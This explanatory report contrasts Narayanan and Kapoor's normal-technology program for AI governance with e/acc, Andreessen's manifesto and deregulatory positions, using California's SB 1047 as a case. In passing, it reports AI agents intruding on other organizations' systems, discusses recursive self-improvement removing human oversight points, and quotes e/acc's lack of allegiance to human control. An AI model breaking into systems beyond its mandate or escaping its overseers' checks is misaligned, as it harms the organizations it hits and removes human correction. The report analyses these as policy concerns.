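# How the Normal-Technology View of AI Governance Differs from Deregulatory Accelerationism

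## The dispute and its basic terms

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that governments should treat artificial intelligence as a "normal" technology. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. They use "normal" to include technologies with large effects, such as electricity and the internet. They claim that AI is a tool people can keep under control, that its effects depend on how people deploy and govern it, and that the largest effects will take decades because firms and institutions change slowly even when the technology changes fast. The policies they derive from these claims make up the normal-technology program.

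Other people reach some of the same conclusions from different starting points. Accelerationists hold that faster AI development is good or necessary in itself and that policy should remove what slows it. The best-known of them belong to an online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Advocates of deregulation think that existing law is mostly sufficient for AI and that new AI-specific rules do more harm than good, but they don't necessarily want AI to develop faster.

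Proponents of the normal-technology view and deregulatory accelerationists both oppose halting AI development and making developers ask the government for permission, so people tend to group them together. But the first group wants more government action on AI, and the second wants less. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that shares the essay's name, argued against licenses and limits on what companies may release. In the same piece they asked the federal government to pass legislation, fund defenses, coordinate its agencies and build early-warning systems. They complained that Washington had done too little. They saw no concrete federal action even on measures that they and people far more worried about AI both accept, such as transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Anyone who believes that new AI rules do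 more harm than good will be suspicious of at least the rules on that list.

### Pause, licensing, preemption, moratorium

A *pause* is a halt, voluntary or legally required, to the development of more capable AI systems. The standard example is the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked AI laboratories to stop developing systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has since called for moderating the pace of development after several companies' AI agents intruded on other organizations' systems, and that the Trump administration rejected a slowdown. In the five national polls Hendrix collected, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that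 AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The polls' wording differed, and thinking that AI is moving too fast does not necessarily mean wanting a legal halt.

*Licensing* means that a developer must have government permission before building or releasing a model. *Certified Safe* (2024) examines a version in which a company would need approval before developing a high-risk frontier model and again before deploying it. Narayanan and Kapoor class licensing as a form of nonproliferation, meaning policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. A duty to test a model or publish a safety plan is not licensing if the developer can proceed without permission, though people in this debate often confuse the two.

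*Preemption* occurs when federal law displaces state law. If Congress set a single national standard for AI safety testing and barred states from adding to it, a California testing law would no longer be enforceable.

In this report, a *moratorium* is a federal ban on enforcing state AI laws for a fixed period. Under a five-year moratorium, a state could keep its AI statute but could not fine a company under it until the five years ended. A moratorium is a temporary form of preemption, and it does not stop anyone from developing AI.

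"Moratorium" has referred to two opposing policies. Signatories of the 2023 letter wrote that if the laboratories would not pause, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium", a line quoted in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. That moratorium would have paused developers' work, whereas the one the US Senate voted down in 2025 would have stopped states from regulating AI and left developers freer than before. An accelerationist could therefore consistently oppose the first and support the second.

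### Regulation before harm and after it

Lawyers also sort rules by when they take effect. *Ex ante* regulation requires or forbids certain conduct before any harm has happened, for example by making a company get a license. *Ex post* regulation applies afterward, typically when a court makes a company pay for damage.

American AI developers are already subject to an ex post rule. Kohler and Klaus (2024) point out in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that the common law of torts (the judge-made law on injuries between private parties) obliges developers to take reasonable care that their products do not harm others. No official checks beforehand whether they have done so. Each company decides for itself how much care is enough, knowing that a court may later disagree.

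Narayanan and Kapoor take their classification of governance approaches from the scholars Marchant and Stevens, who treat risk analysis and precaution as ex ante and liability and resilience as ex post. They agree with Marchant and Stevens that ex ante approaches suit AI badly, because it is hard to establish a system's risks before people deploy it. They consider liability a better fit, though proving what caused a harm can be difficult and the fear of lawsuits may discourage useful work. They favor resilience, a society's capacity to limit and absorb harm. Resilience is not entirely ex post, because it limits damage after something goes wrong but has to be built and paid for in advance. A preference for ex post governance can therefore mean either a great deal of public work now or waiting to see what happens.

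### California's SB 1047

These distinctions began to matter in practice in 2024, when California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047. The bill, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied to "covered models". Initially, these were models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million, along with expensive modifications of them. They were the largest models then expected. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it.

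Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted version. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

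The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June, flatly denied that the bill amounted to licensing. On the definition above, the committee was right, because developers judged their own models and needed no official's approval. But the bill came closer to licensing than the denial suggests. The June version would have required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. The final text still required an auditor but no longer required the certificate.

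The bill also mixed the two kinds of timing. Its duties began before training, but the amendment that a Brookings commentary called most significant narrowed when the state attorney general could sue. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers faced liability if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety.

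The state senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, but the later opposition was broad. According to Fortune (2024), critics that July included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the startup incubator Y Combinator, large technology companies, open-source groups, and three eminent AI researchers, Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun. More than 140 companies signed a letter written by Y Combinator, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The state chamber of commerce led a business coalition, and CalChamber (2024) also cited letters from academics at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published a coalition letter that called the bill a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier".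 Nancy Pelosi, who is not known for favoring deregulation, also opposed the bill.

The industry was divided. Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Microsoft told The Nation (2024) that it was officially neutral but preferred a national law. *In Support of SB 1047*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, lists the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the supporters, along with Elon Musk, and notes that Anthropic moved to qualified approval after the amendments.

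The bill's opponents made arguments that support different policies. Kohler and Klaus record complaints that the bill rested on alarmist fantasies and would hurt American competitiveness, and that it did nothing about more realistic problems such as disinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. Concern about competitiveness is a reason to regulate less, but someone who is sincerely concerned about the neglected problems should welcome a bill that addresses them.

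The argument for leaving regulation to Washington was just as ambiguous. Fortune (2024) reported in September that OpenAI had urged a veto, arguing that federal rules would avoid a patchwork of state laws. Trade associations said that federal standards were already on the way. The Nation objected that Republicans had promised to block meaningful federal legislation and to reverse the executive order that was supposed to produce those standards. Some opponents wanted a federal rule, but it seems fair to suspect that others favored leaving the matter to Washington because they expected no federal rule to arrive.

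Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he objected that it selected models by size and cost, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he expressly disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, as some of the bill's opponents did. He noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. California later passed SB 53, a narrower law based on disclosure.

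### Who the opponents were

Narayanan and Kapoor regard the fight over SB 1047 as the moment when skeptics of catastrophic AI risk came together as a camp. In the Knight essay, they divide the bill's opponents into companies protecting their interests and scholars and "advocates for progress", many of whom thought the state was exceeding its legitimate authority. Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, gives the principle behind that objection, which is that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, SB 1047 depended on unstated premises of that kind, and its justification failed to persuade anyone who did not already share them.

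This is testimony from participants, who offer it as their experience and cite no survey of motives. They have a point about the premises, although "unstated" is not quite right. The operative text lists weapons, cyberattacks and crimes, which hardly anyone would dispute are harms, but the committee's analysis openly presented the bill as a response to loss of control over AI "potentially resulting in human extinction". The charge of overreach is easier to contest. Kohler and Klaus, like the Brookings commentary, held that the bill mostly spelled out a duty of care that tort law already imposed. If so, it added little new restriction on anyone's freedom. But tort law has no equivalent of a protocol that a company must write and publish before training begins, and Kohler and Klaus concede that the bill would have broadened the state's authority.

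What supporters of the normal-technology program would have government do distinguishes them from their neighbors better than their motives do. The division by motive would place a principled libertarian and a principled supporter of the program together among the scholars and advocates. Both would be sincere and worried about legitimacy, but they might agree on nothing except SB 1047. Three questions help show what each would have government do.

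### Three questions

*Should government write rules for concrete harms?* Concrete harms are injuries to identifiable people from particular uses of AI, such as a hiring tool that screens out qualified applicants because of their race, or a fabricated video of a real person. Such harms have already happened, so a rule against them needs no theory about future superintelligence. The legitimacy objection to SB 1047 is therefore much weaker here, and anyone who still opposes such a rule must have another reason.

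*Should government build state capacity?* State capacity is a government's ability to design, fund and carry out policy competently. People who accept the same statute can disagree about whether government should hire engineers who could tell when a company is breaking it. The question also applies to those who favor existing law over new law, since someone must enforce existing law.

*Should policy keep power distributed?* Power over AI can become concentrated in a few companies, in a single regulator, or in the federal government at the expense of the states. Nearly everyone in the SB 1047 debate claimed to oppose concentration. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, warned that the bill would increase reliance on proprietary systems. In an admiring review of Narayanan and Kapoor's work for Jotwell in June 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm wished that they had said more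 about how AI reinforces the power of those who already have too much of it. Acting against the largest developers' power when no license is proposed is a harder test of opposition to concentration than opposing a license because it would entrench those developers.

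## What the normal-technology program proposes

When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal technology in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe today's AI as a tool, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and argue that people should keep control of it. They think people can do so without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology's own development determines its effects on society, so whether AI stays under control must depend on what governments and firms do. They accept this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor 2025), where they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. They describe their forecast as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it, so it could be wrong. Much of the program consists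 of policies that they think would be useful even then.

### From capability to social effect

The program rests on the claim that a more capable AI model changes society only after a long series of further steps. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers, divides these steps into four stages and illustrates them with software engineering.

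In the first stage, researchers improve AI *methods*, so that a language model writes better code. Companies then build *products* around the model, such as agents that write and debug programs. *Early adoption* follows, as individual programmers learn what the products are good for. Many began by letting a model write software with little supervision and have since found more careful ways of working. The last stage is *adaptation*, in which organizations, laws and professional norms change to suit the technology. Narayanan speculates that companies may one day write most of their own software, tailored to each team's needs. He expects adaptation to take decades and thought in July 2026 that it had not really started, even in software. Early adoption and adaptation together make up *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into use across an economy.

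Different things slow each stage. Researchers crowd around popular methods and neglect others. Products have to work reliably, and a capable model does not guarantee that. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. A reliable agent gives consistent results, handles small changes in its environment, detects its own failures, and fails in ways that people can repair. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of a sepsis-prediction tool built by Epic, a health-records company. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that isn't available when a prediction would be useful.

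Organizations change even more slowly. Factory owners at first gained little from replacing their steam engines with electric power. Productivity gains came nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, because owners had to rearrange their factories around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers.

Access to a product is therefore a poor measure of diffusion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor note that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically. That one product change increased use more than a year of user learning had. Redesigning a hospital or a court is surely harder than redesigning a menu, but some of the barriers in the chain can evidently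 be removed very quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policy should concentrate on deployment, when people put AI to use, because they think most benefits and harms arise there. In phishing, for example, a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into giving up a password. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the purpose is marketing or theft, but an email filter or a browser can block the attack regardless of who or what wrote the message. Rules for particular uses follow the same logic. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators adopted new circuit breakers that halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for transparency requirements, which fall on the companies that develop models.

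Slow diffusion is a reason to expect gradual effects on jobs and productivity, but Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about misuse depends on how much AI helps attackers compared with defenders. In their May 2026 essay, which the Knight Institute also published, they acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adapt and can use a new model on the day it comes out. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about the labor market but disagreed about safety. Thompson's position is consistent. The 2025 guide had already said that the economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, and that a reader could accept one set without the other.

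Harm may also occur before deployment, for example if an AI agent breaks into another organization's systems while its developer is still testing it. If such a test counts as deployment, then so does much of what AI companies do in their own laboratories, and rules for deployment would have to apply there too.

### Fast progress, slow effects

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns what happens after AI capabilities improve, and does not predict that they will stop improving. They therefore found it strange that interest in their essay surged in 2025 after GPT-5 disappointed people. They did not see a weak model as evidence for their argument, and said a breakthrough would not be evidence against it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a research organization called STABL, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say outright that they expect capabilities to keep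 improving quickly.

Narayanan compared AI's scale to that of the industrial revolution, and told the machine-learning researchers that he did not have a hammer or a toothbrush in mind when he called AI "normal". He and Kapoor think the social effects of a powerful technology are harder to predict than its technical development. In the 2025 guide they note that the harm some people suffered from chatbots, including what the press called "AI psychosis", surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many predicted had not happened.

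The word "normal" still bothers sympathetic readers. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2025), in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, quotes Ethan Zuckerman's worry that it makes AI sound like something that behaves in familiar ways. Farrell's own, more substantial complaint is that Narayanan and Kapoor allow for sweeping consequences but say little about what these might be. They would probably answer that nobody can say, and that this is why institutions need to be able to handle surprises.

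That answer is reasonable, but it makes the thesis hard to test. The thesis is that many steps separate an AI capability from its effects and that people can intervene along the way. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call this a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological, and an accelerationist could agree with it. The policies depend on two stronger claims, that adaptation will take decades and that controls outside the model will work. The first can at least be measured. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call the adoption rate of new applications a key metric, because regulators could act too late if AI spread very quickly into consequential work.

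### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor build the program around resilience because they do not expect to foresee particular harms. They take the idea from Marchant and Stevens's *Resilience*, a law review article on emerging technologies such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology and AI. A resilient system can change a great deal as long as it preserves its core values and functions. A hospital that loses its computers to an attack is resilient in this sense if it can switch to paper and go on treating patients. Marchant and Stevens compare resilience with two approaches taken before harm occurs, risk analysis and precaution. Risk analysis means estimating how likely and how serious a harm is and setting rules to match, while precaution means restricting a technology until there is good reason to think it safe.

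A summary by ASU College of Law divides resilience measures into procedural and substantive ones. Procedural measures are arrangements for detecting harm early and responding fast. Substantive measures limit the damage itself: stockpiled supplies, proof that a company could pay for the harm it causes, backup regulations that take effect if something goes wrong, and kill switches. SB 1047 included a version of the kill switch by requiring developers to be able to shut a covered model down completely. Evidently, a resilience measure can appear in a bill that, in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many scholars and advocates opposed as government overreach. According to the same summary, Marchant and Stevens wanted to rely less on methods that require accurate predictions, but they did not want resilience to replace risk analysis and precaution entirely.

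Narayanan and Kapoor adapt the idea of resilience to AI by distinguishing harms from shocks. A shock is a sudden change that may or may not hurt anyone. Examples are the theft of a company's model and the release of a powerful open-weight model, which anyone can run or modify because its trained parameters are public. Resilience means making harm less likely after a shock and less severe if it occurs.

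They sort the policies that would do this into four groups:

- *Protecting society's foundations.* These policies support the parts of democracy that AI weakens, such as a free press and equitable labor markets.
- *Building knowledge and institutions.* This group includes research on AI risks, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, technical experts in government, international cooperation and public education about AI.
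- *Direct defenses and warnings.* Here they list early-warning systems, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, mandatory reports of adverse events, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
- *Spreading access and authority.* Governments would promote competition, partly through open-weight models, make AI widely available for defense, and divide regulation among several bodies.

The May 2026 Knight Institute essay gives details of the direct defenses. Schools, hospitals and power grids would use AI to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and bounties for reporting security flaws would cover more than technology companies' products. To prevent biological attacks, governments would improve screening of orders for synthetic biology products and track access to dangerous materials. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that when the first computer worms spread online, people responded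 with better browsers, operating systems and patching rather than restricting access to computers. They admit that the transition was painful and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

They also note that fuzzers, which automatically search software for flaws, have outperformed humans for years and are free to everyone, and that defenders have made good use of them. This is only partly encouraging, because someone with expertise has to turn the flaws a fuzzer finds into attacks, and AI agents can increasingly do that as well.

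Narayanan and Kapoor call all their proposed policies except those on access and authority "no regret", because they would help whatever AI turns out to be. The label only accounts for uncertainty about AI, so someone who doubts that governments spend money well, or thinks reporting duties favor large companies, might still regret several of these policies.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that spreading access and authority would help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligent system, one that far exceeded human abilities, harder to control. They recommend that governments pursue these policies cautiously for now and become better prepared to change course if AI's trajectory changes.

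The most likely reason to change course is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI takes over AI research and builds better versions of itself. The main text of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) plays this down. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the external bottlenecks to remain, and Narayanan's keynote gives the example of clinical trials, which would still need thousands of patients and many years. But in a footnote to the guide, the two write that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test regularly whether AI agents can conduct open-ended research, partly to get early warning.

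Narayanan went further in a 2026 Substack note. He wrote that people do not have to check every task AI performs, as long as the overall process has enough points at which they can oversee it. Full recursive self-improvement could upset that balance because it is a closed loop without such points. He called it arguably a more important and tractable target for regulation than thresholds based on computing power or harm. A rule against closing the loop would regulate how companies develop AI, which the program otherwise prefers to leave alone, so the note is good evidence that the talk of changing course is sincere.

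Some policy choices are hard to reverse, though. A legislature can merge regulators it once kept separate, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have copied it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention this as the reason others want to prohibit such models. A government that waits for a warning can stop only future releases. How much that matters depends on how dangerous the models already in circulation would be by then, which no one can know in advance.

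### Control at the lowest workable level

Narayanan and Kapoor rank the parties that could control an AI system from most to least centralized: governments, model developers, application developers, deployers (the organizations that put AI to use) and end users. Advocates of nonproliferation want control as near the top of this list as possible, but Narayanan and Kapoor usually want it as near the bottom as possible, partly because central control creates a single point of failure and those at the bottom know the circumstances.

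A chatbot could better judge whether a request is malicious if it had access to the user's web searches. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would violate *least privilege*, the security principle that each person or program should have only the access its task requires, and would give thieves a new store of personal data to steal. They would rather the organizations using AI restrict what a system can access, monitor what it does and make its actions reversible where possible. They don't believe a person needs to approve every decision, because they think people given that job tend to approve decisions without examining them.

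Low-level control still involves government. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to produce most of this control, since poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, but they want regulation to strengthen both the ability and the obligation of organizations to keep people in control. A rural hospital made responsible for defending itself against AI-assisted attacks also needs money and expertise, most of which would have to come from higher up.

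Narayanan and Kapoor also favor *polycentricity*, which means dividing regulatory authority among several bodies instead of giving it to one central regulator. Ideally, these bodies would compete. Their model is the American treatment of self-driving cars, in which federal, state and local authorities together set standards, gathered evidence and oversaw companies, and could revoke a company's license. Cruise lost its license, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this was a large part of why it fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. They also think safety helped determine which companies succeeded in general. They compare only four companies, and Tesla's outcome was still uncertain when they wrote, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

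A license to run driverless cars on public roads governs a use of AI and leaves anyone free to build the model, so it is not licensing in the sense defined earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor are thus comfortable with quite strong government powers over how AI is used. In their May 2026 essay, they caution that polycentric governance works only if many decision makers cooperate, and that the United States has become bad at this.

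### Regulation and diffusion

If AI's benefits arrive only through diffusion, slow diffusion delays them. Narayanan and Kapoor call regulation versus diffusion "a false tradeoff" and argue that some rules speed diffusion up. They accept that some rules can do harm, and they criticize laws that label entire fields "high-risk" and laws that recognize only two kinds of decision, fully automated and not. Under the second kind of law, a company that invents a good intermediate form of oversight may face the same paperwork as one with no oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor see these problems as reasons to write more flexible rules.

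One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is the ESIGN Act of 2000. Businesses could already sign contracts online, but they could not be sure that every court would enforce them. The act provided that a signature or contract does not lose its legal force merely because it is electronic. They think this certainty helped people trust digital transactions and so promoted electronic commerce.

Small drones are the other example. How the law applied to them was unclear until 2016, when the Federal Aviation Administration issued rules setting out what commercial operators had to do. Narayanan and Kapoor credit this clarity with a rapid rise in registered drones, certified pilots and uses across industries. The number of certified pilots is weak evidence, because the same rules created the certificate and the count started at zero. The spread of new uses is better evidence. But before 2016 most commercial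 operators had needed individual exemptions to fly at all, so the new rules also loosened restrictions on them.

An advocate of deregulation could support both examples, since the ESIGN Act mainly removed an obstacle and the drone rules replaced a more restrictive system with a simpler one. A third example, which is only a proposal, separates Narayanan and Kapoor more clearly from the deregulatory position. Media organizations are wary of letting chatbots use their journalism, and many of the deals they have made are exploitative, because publishers cannot bargain collectively with much more powerful AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest mandatory negotiation under a regulator's supervision. This would impose a new legal duty on AI companies, but if the idea worked, it would speed diffusion by giving chatbots more journalism to draw on.

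Governments can also fund what Narayanan and Kapoor call the complements of automation, which become more valuable as automation spreads. Their examples are AI literacy, workforce training, open government data and a reliable electricity grid. Private companies tend to underinvest in these because everyone shares the benefits. Slides for a World Bank talk on Kapoor and Narayanan's joint work summarize the advice as "Promote diffusion, not innovation".

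### Safety nets, compensation and taxes

The program also includes redistribution, though the 2025 essay covers it in only one short paragraph. Narayanan and Kapoor include it because they think that, if AI is normal, the most important risks are inequality, heavy job losses in particular occupations, concentrated power, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. All of these come from people and organizations using AI to advance their own interests. They cite the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions and exploitation as well as wealth. The advice in the World Bank slides is to worry about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence".

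They therefore want governments to distribute AI's benefits more equally, strengthen social safety nets and compensate people who lose from automation. They also expect safety nets to reduce public anxiety about AI. They suggest that governments consider taxing AI companies to fund the arts and journalism, which they say AI has harmed. Funding journalism would also support resilience, since a free press is among the foundations they want to protect.

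It is less clear whom to compensate. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that copywriters and translators had seen substantial job losses. A little over a year later, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan described translator employment as more or less stable and cited projections that it would remain so for a decade. A compensation scheme would need firmer evidence about who had lost what.

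The tax may also conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's own principles. They want policies that people with a wide range of values can accept, and they object to restrictions that people can reasonably reject. Taxing a company restricts it less than forbidding it to release a model, and people can see the value of supporting newspapers without believing in superintelligence. But many reasonable people oppose redistribution, and a tax on AI companies would probably raise the price of the products that Narayanan and Kapoor want people to use.

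## What accelerationists and deregulators propose

Three different arguments lead people to oppose new rules for AI. Some accelerationists value the growth of intelligence and technology for its own sake. Others want faster development because they think the United States must stay ahead of China. Classical liberals, who want to limit government's power over individuals, mainly object to making innovators ask for permission. Politicians and investors often use all three arguments at once, but the arguments have different premises, so someone can accept one and reject the rest.

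### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022, a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced the e/acc movement. According to The New Atlantis, some of his peers liked it and others had no idea what it meant. That July, he and another pseudonymous writer, bayeslord, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), a quickly written list of points that starts from physics.

The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter exposed to a source of energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of that energy. Jezos and bayeslord take this to mean that the universe favors futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy, or roughly, disorder. In their account, living things do this by replicating, and intelligence helps them find more resources. Companies and states are "meta-organisms", groups of agents that act as a whole, and markets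 direct resources to the ones useful to civilization. Jezos and bayeslord therefore call capitalism a form of intelligence. They want to advance this process toward what they call the technocapital singularity.

Even if the physics is right, it describes what tends to happen, not what people should want. A commenter on the post imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her decaying body would nourish the ecosystem. Jezos and bayeslord write of following the "will of the universe", but don't explain why anyone should. If they answered that resistance is futile because the universe favors more intelligent systems anyway, there would be no need for a movement to speed things up.

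Their case against regulation is better, and it doesn't depend on thermodynamics. They think officials work with crude models of a chaotic economy and receive information that loses accuracy on its way up the hierarchy. They add that corruption at the top harms everyone below. Jezos and bayeslord also cite Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In their summary, a population's average fitness changes in proportion to the variance in fitness among its members. On this argument, a regulation that makes companies behave alike slows improvement by reducing that variance.

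Fitness in Fisher's theorem means reproductive success. The closest equivalent in a market is whatever makes a company grow, which could be a better product or a better way of hiding a product's faults. More variance speeds up selection for either. Jezos and bayeslord would presumably reply that no regulator knows better than the market what is useful. That is plausible for most products, but less so when the product harms people other than the buyer, as when a criminal uses a chatbot to write phishing emails.

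Narayanan and Kapoor share this distrust of central control but still want public bodies to govern AI, whereas Jezos and bayeslord want the system to adapt by itself. Yet Jezos and bayeslord's argument about variance could support some regulation. They are excited by "network states", online communities with different systems of government that would compete for members. Someone who accepts that idea would have a reason to welcome 50 different state AI laws.

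The two sides disagree most deeply about the role of human beings. Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" of life, and they expect intelligence to move into other materials so that it can spread to the stars. They dismiss the worry that unconscious machines might replace conscious beings, because they think that sufficient intelligence produces consciousness and that consciousness gives an evolutionary advantage. They offer no evidence for either claim. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to stay in control of AI, so they would disagree with e/acc even if both sides supported the same laws.

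### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. 404 Media noted that he linked to two of e/acc's anonymous leaders and repeated their language. But his own argument is mostly about economics.

Andreessen starts from the belief that "everything good is downstream of growth". Growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and he thinks only technology can supply it without limit. He is not worried about population size, though, and Jones (2023) reported that he believes the world's population could reach 50 billion and that people will settle other planets.

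Growth may leave some people worse off, and Andreessen answers that markets are how we take care of strangers. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the Industrial Revolution counts against this, at least in the short run, because it brought exploitation along with wealth. Andreessen could reply that the workers' descendants became far richer, which is true, but labor laws and unions contributed to that, so he couldn't credit markets alone.

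Andreessen also believes that more technology can solve any material problem, including problems that technology caused. It may eventually do so, but a solution does little for people who can't afford it, and some harms are permanent by the time it arrives. Andreessen would reply that delaying technology also harms people.

Marc Andreessen writes in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that slowing AI will cost lives, and that deaths which a prevented AI could have averted are "a form of murder". He reasons that AI will save lives, so whoever delays its development is responsible for the deaths that occur in the meantime. He counts the lives that AI might save but leaves out those it might take. By the same reasoning, a company that released a dangerous model too early would be guilty of murder for any deaths it caused.

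The normal-technology view differs most on the step about delay. If the delay in new treatments comes from clinical trials and hospital procedures, a more capable model will not save many patients until those change. Andreessen could answer that a better model would pick better drugs to test, so fewer trials would fail. How much time this would save is an empirical question that he doesn't try to settle. Someone who wanted to save lives quickly might do more good by improving trials than by defending AI companies from regulators.

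Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) noted that optimists like Andreessen and people who want to pause AI development both think AI will determine civilization's fate, while some academics dismiss both sides' claims as hype. Narayanan and Kapoor fit into none of these groups, since they expect AI to have large effects but think people and institutions will determine what those effects are.

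The manifesto is still part of a16z's public message. In January 2026 the firm reposted a conversation in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss it. The accompanying summary is much milder than the manifesto and describes technology as a force for growth that can also help marginalized communities.

### A comparison of three manifestos

Meyer (2023) argued that Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" is both political and utopian, despite Andreessen's denials. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) reached a similar conclusion more systematically. They studied what Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, calls sociotechnical imaginaries, or shared visions of a desirable future that people hope to reach through science and technology.

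Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one text to represent each of three camps. Andreessen's manifesto represented accelerationism. A problem statement in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligence could kill everyone represented concern about existential risk. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's effects on marginalized communities, represented critical scholarship. They asked what future each text describes, who wins and loses, what role technology plays, and how much freedom people have to change course.

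Oldenburg and Papyshev found that Andreessen divides society into builders, who create progress, and regulators and skeptics, who obstruct it. He treats market success as evidence of moral worth and dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists" without answering them. He rejects technological determinism in theory, but thinks that free markets and technology lead to prosperity and that any other path leads to failure. Oldenburg and Papyshev call this another kind of determinism. They found a version of it in all three texts, since each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy.

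Oldenburg and Papyshev closely read one text per camp, so their analysis can't establish what accelerationists in general believe. They chose an individual to represent accelerationism because the movement has few formal organizations. The e/acc notes fit their description and are, if anything, more deterministic, because they derive the direction of history from physics. But the classification has only one category for opponents of regulation, so it leaves out libertarians who make no predictions about AI. It also has no camp for Narayanan and Kapoor, although the pragmatic approach that Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend, which judges policies by their observable results, has much in common with the normal-technology program.

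Oldenburg and Papyshev also see accelerationism in government. They cite President Trump's 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which presents AI as a strategic race. They acknowledge they can't explain how such ideas reach policymakers. A politician who talks like Andreessen may have read him, may have heard from lobbyists, or may just be worried about China.

### The race with China

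Race accelerationists think the United States must develop AI faster than China and export it more widely, so that other countries come to depend on American chips and models. They need not believe that faster progress is good in itself, and their reason for hurrying would disappear if China had no AI industry. The e/acc notes, however, are about civilization as a whole and mention China's government only as an example of mass surveillance.

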